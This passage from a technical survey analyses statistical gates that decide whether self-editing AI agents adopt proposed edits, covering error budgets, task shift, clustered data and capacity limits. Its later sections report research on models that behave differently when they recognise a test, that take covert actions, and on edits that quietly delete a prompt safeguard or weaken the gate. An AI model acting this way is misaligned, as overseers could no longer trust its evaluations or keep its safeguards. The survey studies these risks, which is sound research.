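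Gao and colleagues compared five gates on two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and DROP, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. They tested each benchmark with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and did five runs of 30 rounds in each of the six settings. The gates used 200 validation tasks per benchmark, and the researchers measured the true effects on another 300. The table gives averages over the six settings.

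| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Improving edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

TRUST reduced the share of inferior acceptances from 45.59 to 2.78 per cent. It also had the highest average gain, but it beat the greedy gate by only 1.2 points, and the greedy gate gained more in two of the six settings. The greedy gate was less stable, as its largest fall from an earlier score averaged 5 points per run, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

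The measured share of inferior acceptances was much better than the theorem guaranteed. Gao and colleagues set $q$ to 0.30 and the tolerance to 10 points, which guaranteed that, on average, at most 30 per cent of accepted edits would lower performance by 10 points or more. The guarantee didn't cover smaller losses, and it depended on their assumption about reused tasks. PACE had an even lower share, without any guarantee about it.

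The Statistical Gödel Machine's poor result comes partly from the tests used for it in this comparison. With 200 tasks and a 5 per cent error budget divided as $\delta/[k(k+1)]$, an edit would need a measured gain of 28 points to pass the tenth Hoeffding test. The two versions of the machine accepted only three edits between them. PACE and TRUST used betting tests, which can be much less demanding, so the table doesn't show how much of the poor result comes from limiting the chance of any error in the run.

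### Simulations with known effects

Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same betting test with and without a run-level budget. Their program estimates the integrals of 36 functions by dividing the range of each function into intervals. An edit can change only the number of intervals, for which there are seven options. The researchers calculated every result in advance, so they knew the true effect of each edit.

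The simulation consisted of 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A candidate first had to do better than the incumbent on eight randomly drawn functions. One gate adopted every candidate that passed this screening. The other gates retested these candidates on up to 1,024 new draws before deciding whether to adopt them. The score is the percentage of functions for which the estimate was accurate enough.

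| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation at 5 per cent for each edit | None observed | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation with a 5 per cent budget for the run | None observed | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | None | 47.2% | 0 |

The run-level gate used 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone and raised the final score by 1.8 points. It made no errors in 2,000 runs, which puts its error rate in this simulation below about 0.2 per cent. But confirming each edit at 5 per cent worked just as well and used slightly fewer evaluations. The experiment is therefore good evidence for confirming edits on more than eight tasks, but it doesn't show that a run-level budget improves on per-edit control.

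When Wu and colleagues required more accurate estimates, even the screening gate made no false acceptances. All three gates that could accept edits reached the same final score, but the run-level gate used about three times as many evaluations as the screening gate.

In another simulation, the proposer drew edits at random from a mixture of useful, useless and harmful ones. Large improvements added either 0.25 or 0.10 on an artificial scale, small ones added 0.05, and harmful edits subtracted 0.10. Each row again summarises 2,000 runs of 40 rounds.

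| Large improvement | Gate | Runs with only no-effect errors | Runs with a harmful edit | Useful edits per run | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 per cent per edit | 3.90% | 0.05% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | 5 per cent per run | 0.15% | 0% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5 per cent per edit | 3.90% | 0.05% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 5 per cent per run | 0.15% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The run-level budget prevented errors in about 76 of every 2,000 runs, but only one of those runs contained a harmful edit. The others had adopted edits with no effect. With this budget, the gate accepted fewer useful edits, and where the improvements were small it lost three quarters of the final gain. The per-edit gate also kept its error rate below 5 per cent for the whole run, although it doesn't guarantee this. Screening removed most of the useless edits before they reached the test.

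In the simulation with integrals, by contrast, every run in which the screening gate made an error contained a harmful edit. The percentage of runs with a false acceptance therefore doesn't show how much damage a gate allows. A designer might reasonably tolerate several edits with no effect to keep one real improvement, but a run-level limit makes more sense when a single harmful edit would do serious damage or be hard to undo.

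### Improvements that the gate misses

Stricter levels require more tasks. At the 5 per cent level, about 7,200 tasks were enough to give the Hoeffding test an 80 per cent chance of accepting a real gain of 5 points. Under the schedule $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ with $\delta=0.05$, the same formula gives about 13,100 tasks at the tenth level and about 18,200 at the hundredth.

If every test uses fresh tasks, the first ten tests together need about 113,000 tasks, compared with 72,000 if all ten used the 5 per cent level. The size of the gain affects the number of tasks more than the schedule does. Halving the gain to 2.5 points quadruples every figure, and the remaining gains must shrink as an agent approaches the maximum score.

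If the number of tasks can't grow, the gate misses more improvements instead. Wu and colleagues calculated this for a candidate that wins 55 per cent of its disagreements, with at most 512 disagreements per test. They compared their betting test, which used a stake of 0.2, with an upper limit on what any valid test could achieve.

| Level | Chance of acceptance, betting test | Highest possible chance |
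|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First level of the schedule (2.5 per cent) | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Tenth level | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth level | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The betting test was far from the best possible, since a stake of 0.2 is slightly too large for this candidate and the test's wealth tends to shrink. The test therefore missed some improvements in the simulation because of its stake. But by the tenth test, no valid method could have accepted this candidate more than about one time in seven. To accept it more often, the designer would have to collect more data or allow a higher risk of error.

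*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* reports an experiment in which a promising edit lacked enough evidence. The experiment used DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. A language model proposed changes to the software around a coding agent, while the agent's model stayed fixed. To qualify, an edit had to add at least 5 points to the overall score through tasks the agent had previously failed. On tasks the agent had previously solved, the edit's average change in either direction could be at most 50 points.

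The gate rejected one candidate with an estimated contribution of 14.6 points on the 48 validation tasks because the lower confidence bound was only 3.8 points. The researchers later ran the candidate and the incumbent three more times on 56 separate tasks. The lower bound was then 5.5 points for the contribution and 5.6 for the overall gain.

The rejection was correct under the rule, because the validation results were still compatible with a contribution of less than 5 points. The later evidence is limited, since it concerns average performance on those 56 tasks and the researchers examined this candidate because it had already done well on them. But it suggests that the gate rejected a useful edit because there was too little data.

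The same problem probably affected other candidates. About a third of the 288 proposed edits met the requirements according to the point estimates from the separate tasks, but only two passed validation. Some of that third will have met the requirements by luck, and the confidence intervals were wide. Evaluating rejected edits this way is still useful when a run stalls. If few of them are good, the proposer needs improving, but if many are, the gate needs more data.

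### When acceptances run out

If the number of tasks per test is fixed, shrinking levels can eventually stop all progress. With ten pass-or-fail tasks per test, the best possible result is ten wins and no losses, for which the sign test gives $p=2^{-10}$, or about 0.00098. The seventh level of the schedule is 0.00089, so even a perfect result can't pass from the seventh test onwards. With 40 tasks per test, this happens only after about 234,000 tests, but small improvements become practically undetectable much earlier.

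Wu and colleagues prove a more general result. It applies if no possible set of test results is more than $C$ times as likely for the actual candidate as it would be for a worthless one, with the same $C$ for every test. A test that accepts the worthless candidate with probability at most $\alpha_k$ can then accept the actual one with probability at most $C\alpha_k$. Adding up over all tests gives

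$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total number of acceptances}]\le C\sum_k\alpha_k\le C\delta.$$

The expected number of acceptances is finite even in an endless run, so the probability of infinitely many is zero. If each test has at most $N$ wins or losses, $C$ can be $2^N$, because a certain win is twice as likely as heads from a fair coin. With 512 results, the bound $2^{512}\delta$ shows that the acceptances will end but is far too large to predict when.

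The conclusion holds only if the total budget is finite and the evidence from each test is limited. Levels that shrink towards zero are not enough, because their sum may be infinite. A designer can also avoid the conclusion by giving later tests more tasks. By the Hoeffding formula, the 10,000th test needs about 27,800 tasks to detect a gain of 5 points, roughly twice as many as the tenth. Resetting the budget would also let the gate accept edits again, but the original error limit would no longer cover the whole run.

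A limit on the share of bad edits can delay or avoid this problem if useful edits keep arriving, because each acceptance raises the later levels. TRUST is designed for a planned number of rounds.

### Small losses that add up

The question of repeated updates arose in medical software before it arose for self-editing agents. As Wu and colleagues recount, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied rules for approving successive changes to models that make medical predictions. They were concerned partly with approval by non-inferiority, which only requires that a new version be not much worse than an approved one. A series of such approvals can gradually lower performance, which they called bio-creep. They also found that a gate can lose its ability to approve good changes as it uses up its error budget.

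Like SEAL, TRUST can let performance decline over a series of edits. With a tolerance of 10 points, the gate could accept five edits that each lose 9 points, 45 in total, and still have a bad share of zero. The lower bound that Gao and colleagues prove for the final gain therefore subtracts every loss within the tolerance. No such decline occurred in their experiments, where the largest fall from an earlier score averaged at most 0.27 points in any setting.

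The tolerance greatly reduces the number of tasks needed to accept a good edit. If an edit's real gain is 5 points, showing that it beats the incumbent takes about 7,200 tasks, but showing only that it isn't 10 points worse takes about 800, because the true effect is then 15 points above the limit instead of 5.

A designer can keep most of this advantage and still prevent a long decline by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version, such as the original agent. If each candidate must also be within 10 points of that version, the total loss can't exceed 10 points unless one of these additional tests makes an error. The additional tests need their own share of the error budget.

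## Does a passed test still hold once the agent is in use?

A certificate describes how the candidate performs on the kind of tasks tested, under the test's conditions. Wu and colleagues state that its premises need to be reconsidered if the score, the distribution of tasks or the state of the system changes afterwards. Any of these can change within days, even if everyone followed the protocol.

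### When the tasks change

Let $P$ be the distribution of tasks in the test, $Q$ the distribution in use and $\eta$ the total variation distance between them. We can then draw pairs of tasks, one from $P$ and one from $Q$, so that the two are identical with probability $1-\eta$. The paired difference between candidate and incumbent can change only in the remaining share $\eta$ of draws. At worst it changes from 1, where only the candidate succeeds, to $-1$, where only the incumbent does. Hence

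$$\Delta_Q\;\ge\;\Delta_P-2\eta.$$

A certified gain of 4 points can therefore vanish at $\eta=0.02$. Suppose 2 per cent of the test tasks use an old file format that only the candidate can read. In use, tasks in a new format that only the incumbent can read replace them, and the other 98 per cent of tasks stay the same. The old format added 2 points to the candidate's gain and the new one subtracts 2, so the gain falls from 4 points to zero.

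This is the worst case. If both versions succeed on the new tasks, or both fail, the gain falls by only 2 points, but a team would need results on those tasks to know that.

Measuring $\eta$ takes a lot of data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* gives a method that sorts tasks into categories fixed in advance and compares how often each category occurs in the test and in use. With ten categories and 10,000 tasks from each source, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is 0.059. The allowance $2\eta$ would then be almost 12 points even if the frequencies matched exactly. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 346,000 tasks from each source.

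The agent doesn't have to run these tasks, so a large log of requests might be enough. However, the method also assumes that a given version does about equally well on all tasks in a category. If bug reports remain 30 per cent of requests but become harder, the frequencies won't show it.

### When the edit changes the tasks

An edit can change which tasks the agent receives. For example, if a coding agent improves by 4 points on both easy and hard tasks, its users may respond by giving it more hard ones.

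| Version | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Success rate, 10% hard | Success rate, 20% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80% | 20% | 74% | 68% |
| Candidate | 84% | 24% | 78% | 72% |

The candidate is 4 points better on either mix. But if the edit raises the share of hard tasks from 10 to 20 per cent, the success rate falls from 74 to 72 per cent. Users may still be better off, since they now get help with problems they used to solve themselves. The certificate is still true as a comparison on the same tasks, but it isn't a prediction that the success rate will rise.

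*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* shows that this kind of shift can reduce the gain by at most $\eta$, rather than $2\eta$, where $\eta$ is now the distance between the tasks each version attracts. Only the candidate's score changes, because the test already measured the incumbent on the tasks it attracts. In the example, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the gain falls by 6 points, from 4 to $-2$. The candidate's own distribution of tasks doesn't exist until people use it, which is too late for the decision to adopt it. A gate that allows for this shift therefore needs a limit on $\eta$ from another source.

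The effect can be much larger when other agents adapt to the new version. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with card games and other multi-agent environments. In Leduc poker, a very small form of poker, some updates were favoured by a test that used few resources. Of these, 2.5 per cent were harmful when opponents had one step to adapt, and 51.7 per cent were harmful when they had eight. In 51 of 90 decisions across three environments, none of the options that scored best in this kind of test was among the best once the environment had responded.

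These rates come entirely from simulations. They are more relevant to agents that trade, negotiate or defend against attackers than to a maths tutor, which has no opponents trying to exploit it.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a test can be accurate for agents in general and wrong about every proposed edit. For example, if 100 versions have true scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and a test swaps the scores of two neighbours, its average error is only 0.0002. But if every proposed edit replaces the better of those two versions with the worse one, the test scores each harmful edit as an improvement. A benchmark that ranks published models correctly may therefore still be wrong about the small differences between an agent's successive versions.

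### Tasks that resemble one another

A test can also contain less evidence about future tasks than its size implies. Suppose it has 500 coding tasks, ten from each of 50 repositories (software projects). If the results were independent with variance $\sigma^2$, their average would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. If any two results from the same repository have correlation $\rho$, each result also has a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with the other $m-1$ results from its repository. Adding these up gives

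$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big).$$

The factor in brackets is called the design effect. With $m=10$ and $\rho=0.3$ it is 3.7, so the 500 tasks carry about as much information as $500/3.7\approx135$ independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to safety tests whose prompts come from a few templates.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and real correlations may be lower. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found correlations between 0.082 and 0.155 within repositories for three features of coding agents' behaviour, but it didn't measure the correlation for task success. At those values, the 500 tasks would be equivalent to between 209 and 288 independent tasks.

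For an acceptance gate, the relevant correlation is between paired differences. A difficult repository may lower both versions' scores without affecting the difference between them. But an edit that suits one project's testing tools might fix all ten of its tasks. The sign test would count ten wins and no losses, giving a $p$ of about 0.001. Yet one project is not enough to tell whether the edit helps more projects than it harms. With 60 wins and 40 losses, $p$ is 0.028 if the tasks are independent, but about 0.15 if the paired differences within each project have a correlation of 0.3.

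The safest remedy is to treat each repository as one observation. The gate averages the ten paired differences from each repository and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the 50 averages. This is valid for any correlation within repositories, as long as the repositories are drawn independently, but the margin at 95 per cent confidence grows from 10.9 points to 34.6. Using 135 as the sample size would give a smaller margin, but that isn't valid under Hoeffding's inequality, because the design effect describes only the variance.

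*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the results to estimate how strongly scores within a group are correlated. A group counts as one observation if its scores agree perfectly, and every task counts separately if the scores are uncorrelated. The method needs many groups; *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a nominal 5 per cent test has a real error rate of 8 to 12 per cent. In the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right error rate at every sample size, but it had the advantage of assuming the same model that generated the data.

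Repeated attempts at the same task also form a group. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran each model five times on 15 tasks. Treating every attempt as independent would typically have made the confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.5.

If the agent will work only on the same 50 projects, tasks drawn independently from each project can count as separate observations, because the claim covers only those projects.

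### New tools and new models

The tasks can stay the same while the agent's surroundings change. A website may move a button, a tool may return its results in a new format, or a provider may replace the language model.

The $2\eta$ bound is useful only if such a change affects few tasks. We can treat the surroundings as part of each task. If 3 per cent of tasks involve the redesigned website, then $\eta$ is at most 0.03 and the gain can fall by at most 6 points. A new language model affects every task, so $\eta$ may be 1, and the bound then allows any loss.

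A model update can easily reverse the effect of a prompt. An instruction to write out every step may help a weak model but distract a stronger one. The certificate for the new prompt is based on a comparison with the old prompt on the old model, so it doesn't show which prompt is better on the updated model. If another company hosts the model, the team may not notice the update.

Changing the underlying model can also expose damage that the test couldn't detect. Suppose the prompt forbids the agent to use other people's passwords, and the current model would refuse to do so anyway. An edit that deletes this rule while improving something else will pass, because the deletion doesn't affect the test results. If the team later switches to a cheaper model that doesn't refuse, neither the prompt nor the model will stop the agent from using those passwords.

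*Masked Erosion* (2026) studies this situation. It gives the proposer a prompt with several safeguards, tests the candidates partly on tasks that contain a trap such as another user's credential, and then uses the accepted prompt with a different model. The paper assumes that the operator doesn't repeat the safety check after the switch and doesn't estimate how often operators skip it in practice.

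*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping separate version records for each component and for the reference used to evaluate it, so that a team can identify which certificates a change affects. When the model changes, the team still has to rerun the old and new prompts on the new one.

### Candidates that recognise a test

A candidate may behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated. More test tasks don't solve this problem, because they only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely.

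Suppose the incumbent succeeds on 55 per cent of tasks everywhere. The candidate succeeds on 70 per cent when it recognises a test and 50 per cent otherwise, and it recognises half of the test tasks. Its expected test score is 60 per cent, a gain of 5 points. With 10,000 tasks the margin is 2.4 points, so the candidate will probably pass, but in use it succeeds on only 50 per cent of tasks, 5 points below the incumbent. With 100,000 tasks the margin shrinks to 0.8 points, and the candidate is even more likely to pass. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a gate that selects edits by their test scores will favour an edit that makes the agent more careful only during tests.

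Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, tested whether models would secretly pursue their own goals in artificial situations. The researchers also tracked evaluation awareness, or how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. In an experimental OpenAI training run, this rose from 2 per cent in an early version of the model to 20.6 per cent in a late one, as Apollo's Hobbhahn explained in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, which therefore can't explain the rise.

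The researchers also trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from the user. The rate of these actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, while evaluation awareness rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. Adding or removing remarks in the model's reasoning about being tested changed the rate of covert actions, so some of the measured improvement probably came from the model recognising the tests.

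Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem is growing. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being evaluated. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Researchers can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment that weakened the model's internal signals of being tested or monitored. The model then cooperated more with harmful requests, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little.

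Counting a model's remarks about being tested may miss many cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The studies also concern safety tests, where a model may have a reason to behave differently. They don't show that models solve ordinary maths problems differently when tested, so the risk is clearest for a gate whose score measures safety or honesty.

### Subtracting an allowance for shift

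Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds an allowance for shift into the gate. The system, called SEA, keeps the language model fixed and edits the software around it. For each edit, the gate compares the candidate's rewards $R_c$ with the incumbent's rewards $R_s$ on the same tasks and calculates

$$\mathrm{LCB}=\mathrm{lower}(R_c-R_s)-\varepsilon\,W_1(R_c,R_s).$$

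The first term is a lower confidence bound on the gain, and the bound remains valid however often the gate checks it. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far apart the two sets of rewards are. The gate can calculate it by sorting each set from lowest to highest and averaging the gaps between rewards of the same rank. The factor $\varepsilon$ represents how strongly the agent's environment responds to a change in the agent. The gate adopts the edit if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss.

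With pass-or-fail results, $W_1$ is the difference between the two success rates. If the measured gain is 6 points with a lower bound of 2 points, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the gate subtracts $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$ points from the lower bound, leaving 0.8 points.

The correction can miss important differences between the versions. If both succeed on 60 per cent of tasks, $W_1$ is zero and the gate subtracts nothing, even though they may succeed on quite different tasks and attract different users. The rewards also come from the test, before anyone has responded to the new version, so any information about that response has to come from $\varepsilon$.

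Sengupta acknowledges that the correction depends on a knowable limit for $\varepsilon$. SEA estimates this limit by changing the settings that choose among strategy instructions and measuring how much the rewards move. That may be a poor guide to how users will respond to a new tool. The gate also widens its margin if the incumbent's scores show a trend. The trend test was designed for changes from outside the system, so Sengupta treats it as a heuristic when the agent causes the change. The individual statistical methods have published proofs, but Sengupta describes their combination as something "we do not prove safe".

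The paper's main results don't test this gate either, because it took too long and was left out of the runs. In single runs on 52 software repair tasks, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another.

### Confirmation in real use

A more direct remedy is to draw the test from real use. After freezing the candidate, the team selects recent requests at random and runs both versions of the agent on copies of them. The team then doesn't need to estimate how much a benchmark differs from real tasks, but it does have to assume that future requests will resemble recent ones and that someone can score the answers without a prepared key.

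Requests close together in time may also resemble one another. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* shows that sampling requests far apart, on a schedule fixed in advance, can reduce or remove this dependence. The paper also requires a new sample after every adopted edit, because the new version may attract different tasks.

Recorded requests can't show how people or other agents will respond to the candidate. A staged release can. The team sends a small random share of live tasks to the candidate and the rest to the incumbent. Random assignment gives both versions the same distribution of tasks, with the current tools and without an artificial test to recognise. Each task goes to only one version, so the results aren't paired. If the candidate gets $n_c$ tasks and the incumbent $n_s$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

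$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2}\left(\frac1{n_c}+\frac1{n_s}\right)}.$$

With 1,000 tasks for the candidate and 19,000 for the incumbent, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is 4.0 points. Each further stage needs its own share of the error budget. If one person sends many related requests, the team should randomly assign and count users instead of requests.

A small release may not provoke the response from competitors that a full one would. In the poker simulations, most of the harmful reversals appeared only after opponents had several steps to adapt. A trial with 5 per cent of users might end before competitors notice the new version. It also exposes real users to an unconfirmed agent and will probably miss rare disasters.

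When realistic trials take too many resources to run for every candidate, Wang and colleagues' method, PIVOT-KG, selects which ones to run. It uses earlier pairs of results from realistic and less demanding tests to predict which trial is most likely to improve the final choice. In a driving simulation with eight candidates, the chosen update fell short of the best available one by 0.0055 on average, compared with 0.0435 when the trials were spread evenly. The advantage was also substantial in Leduc poker, but small in another poker game and unclear in the Melting Pot games. PIVOT-KG does not limit the probability of a false acceptance, so its choice still needs a confirmation test.

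Pu and colleagues distinguish the claim that an edit helped from the claim that its gain persists. The second claim requires evidence that the running system uses the edit and that the gain reappears when measured again. One way to monitor the gain is to keep sending a small random share of tasks to the old version. If both versions' success rates fall equally, the tasks or tools have probably become harder. If only the new version's rate falls, the edit is losing its advantage.

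The team must account for repeated checks, for example by using a betting test, and it must not let old results hide a recent decline. If the new version leads by 4 points for nine weeks and then falls 10 points behind in the tenth, it still leads by an average of 2.6 points over the ten weeks.

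## Does the guarantee cover later edits, or edits to the evaluator?

An agent can also change after passing a test, even if nobody proposes another edit. Suppose a coding agent starts with 200 notes from earlier work and writes a new one after every task. The gate compares the agent with the incumbent on 2,400 fresh tasks and restores the same 200 notes before each task. The measured gain is 8 points and the margin is 5, so the real gain is at least 3 points at 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 tasks in use, the agent has 1,200 notes.

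The certificate still holds for the version with the original 200 notes, which the team can restore at any time. It doesn't cover the agent with 1,200 notes, because nobody has tested that agent.

A weaker claim about the current agent survives for a while if notes matter only when the software retrieves them and adds them to the model's input. Let $\rho$ be the share of tasks on which the new notes change what the software retrieves. On all other tasks, the current agent behaves like the tested one. A changed input can lower the score on a task by at most 1, so

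$$\Delta_{\text{now}}\;\ge\;\Delta_{\text{tested}}-\rho.$$

If $\rho$ is 2 per cent, the gain is still at least 1 point. If $\rho$ is above 3 per cent, the certificate no longer implies any gain. An agent that takes notes after every task will probably pass that level quickly.

Keeping more notes doesn't necessarily help an agent. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that accumulated skills can impair an agent's retrieval and performance, that accumulated experience can weaken its safety, and that poisoned memories can redirect its later actions. A test that resets the agent's memory before each task can't detect these effects. If an edit makes the agent write misleading notes, the reset deletes them before they can affect later tasks.

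### Testing the updating rule

To certify the rule for taking notes, the gate has to test whole series of tasks. Both versions start with the same notes and work through the same 500 tasks in the same order, keeping whatever they write. The difference between their average scores counts as one observation. With 30 such series, each version attempts 15,000 tasks, but Hoeffding's margin is 45 points because there are only 30 observations.

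The sign test is less demanding, since 20 wins in 30 series give a $p$ of 0.049. However, it supports only the claim that the new rule wins more than half of such series. A rule that wins 20 series by 1 point each and loses 10 by 5 points each is worse on average.

Either result applies only to series of 500 tasks, so the notes could still become harmful by task 5,000. Even a rule that is better on average can fill one agent's memory with bad notes.

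A team can avoid testing the rule by separating learning from use. The running agent keeps the tested memory, while a copy collects new notes. From time to time, the team freezes the copy and tests it on fresh tasks as an ordinary candidate. The running agent has therefore always been tested, but users don't benefit from new notes until the copy passes, and every test uses part of the error budget.

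A rule for producing edits needs a similar comparison. Pu and colleagues recommend running the old and revised rules from the same starting point, with equal budgets for further improvement, and comparing the resulting agents. Without equal budgets, a rule could look better just because it used more computing.

### Judging a change by its whole future

Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to judge a change by all its later effects. At time $t$, a typical utility function for the machine is

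$$u(s,\mathit{Env})=\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\,\middle|\,s,\mathit{Env}\right],$$

where $s$ is the state of the machine, $\mathit{Env}$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ the end of the machine's life. The expectation is over the environment's possible behaviour, described by $\mu$. This utility would judge a rule for taking notes by all the rewards that follow, including those that depend on notes not yet written.

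To prevent destructive later rewrites, Schmidhuber's machine makes a change only after proving that the change is useful, taking into account all the later self-changes it affects. The machine therefore needs no separate proof about its rule for making further changes, but the guarantee still depends on whether its axioms are true.

A statistical certificate does not cover later edits or edits to the evaluator. A gate that tests current performance would favour an edit that gains 3 points today but leaves the agent unable to revise its tools. It would reject an edit that lowers today's score by 1 point but makes every later edit better.

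Some search methods estimate these later effects from experience. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) builds on a system that pools an agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 12 of 20 tasks, but its three revised versions solve 6 each. Its pooled success rate is 37.5 per cent. Another agent solves 8, but its three revised versions solve 14 each, for a pooled rate of 62.5 per cent. The search would tend to develop the second agent further. The pooled rate is a sensible guide for a proposer, but it covers only descendants that already exist and doesn't limit the probability of a false acceptance.

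### When an agent outgrows its data

A team might want a promise that, with enough data, the agent will come close to the best version it could reach. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues prove when such a promise is possible. Their agent learns to classify examples and can also change the family of models it chooses from.

The answer depends on the family's *capacity*, measured by its VC dimension. A family shatters a set of examples if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some model in the family gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter.

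The family of models that label every number above some threshold "yes" and all others "no" has VC dimension 1, because these models can give a single number either label but can't label the lower of two numbers "yes" and the higher "no". If the label instead depends on the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$, it can change up to $d$ times along the number line, and the family's VC dimension is $d+1$.

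For a self-modifying agent, the relevant family $\mathcal G$ contains every model in every family that the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting edits. Wang and colleagues prove that distribution-free learning is possible if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal G)\le K \quad\text{for some finite } K.$$

"Distribution-free" means that, for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, a single sample size is enough for the learner to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best model in the family with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution of examples.

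If the capacity is at most $K$ and there are $m$ examples, a standard theorem bounds the gap between measured and true loss, for all the models at once, by a quantity of order $\sqrt{(K+\ln(1/\delta))/m}$. The model with the lowest measured loss therefore has a true loss close to the lowest among the models.

If the capacity has no limit, the family can shatter a set of $2m$ points for any sample size $m$. Suppose we label these points by coin toss and draw the examples from them at random. The learner sees at most $m$ of the points and can only guess the labels of the others, so it is wrong on at least a quarter of all examples on average. Yet some model in the family labels all $2m$ points correctly. More examples don't help, because the family can also shatter a larger set.

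The paper shows how an agent could reach this position through edits that all look reasonable. Suppose each edit raises the degree of the agent's polynomial by one. The larger family includes the smaller one, so the best fit to the data can't get worse. The agent's utility also includes a bonus for capacity, so it can always prove that the next increase is worthwhile. After $t$ edits the VC dimension has grown by at least $t$, and it can keep growing without limit.

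The bonus is a strong assumption. An agent rewarded only for fit would stop once it fitted every example, which takes a degree of at most $m-1$ for $m$ distinct points. Its capacity could still become as large as its sample, which is too large for a useful guarantee. Wang and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't depend on the bonus, since any rule that allows unlimited growth leads to the same result.

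An agent's capacity is finite on a real computer, because an agent stored in $N$ bits has at most $2^N$ versions and therefore a VC dimension of at most $N$. In practice, what matters is how large that capacity is compared with the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than this worst-case theory predicts, so an agent without the guarantee may still learn well.

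### The two gates

Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting an edit. The capacity gate requires that every model the edit makes available belong to a reference family with capacity at most $K$, fixed before anyone sees the validation data. The validation gate requires the candidate $c$ to beat the incumbent $s$ by a wide margin:

$$\hat L(c)\;\le\;\hat L(s)-(2\varepsilon+\tau).$$

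Here $\varepsilon$ is a margin that holds for every model in the reference family at once, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. If that margin holds, then

$$L(c)\le\hat L(c)+\varepsilon\le\hat L(s)-\varepsilon-\tau\le L(s)-\tau.$$

Every accepted edit therefore lowers the true loss by at least $\tau$, which limits how many edits the gate can accept. If the initial loss is 0.40, the best possible loss is 0.10 and $\tau$ is 0.02, the gate can accept at most 15.

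The capacity limit has to apply to the whole reference family. If each edit gives the agent one fixed table of answers, a family containing only that table has capacity zero, so checking each edit separately would miss that the family of all possible tables has unlimited capacity.

Because $\varepsilon$ covers the whole family, the gate can use the same validation set for any number of edits, even if earlier results shape later candidates. But covering the whole family can require a very large margin. If the maths agent's prompt can contain up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about $10^{5000}$ possible prompts. With 10,000 problems, $\varepsilon$ would then be 76 points, so no edit could pass. Even with a million problems, an edit would need a measured gain of more than 15 points.

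The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot weaken the gates. If it may edit them, something else has to check those edits, and that check needs protection too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every edit to the gates to preserve the capacity limit, but they don't claim to have solved this regress.

### Why a single candidate needs no capacity limit

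The bound for a single candidate doesn't depend on capacity at all, but it is consistent with the capacity theorem. It limits only the error in measuring a model that someone has already chosen, and doesn't guarantee that learning will succeed.

A test on fresh examples would accurately measure the error rate of the learner that guesses the coin-toss labels, and a valid gate would rarely adopt that learner over a better incumbent. The certificate would be correct even though the learner had failed to find the perfect model in its family.

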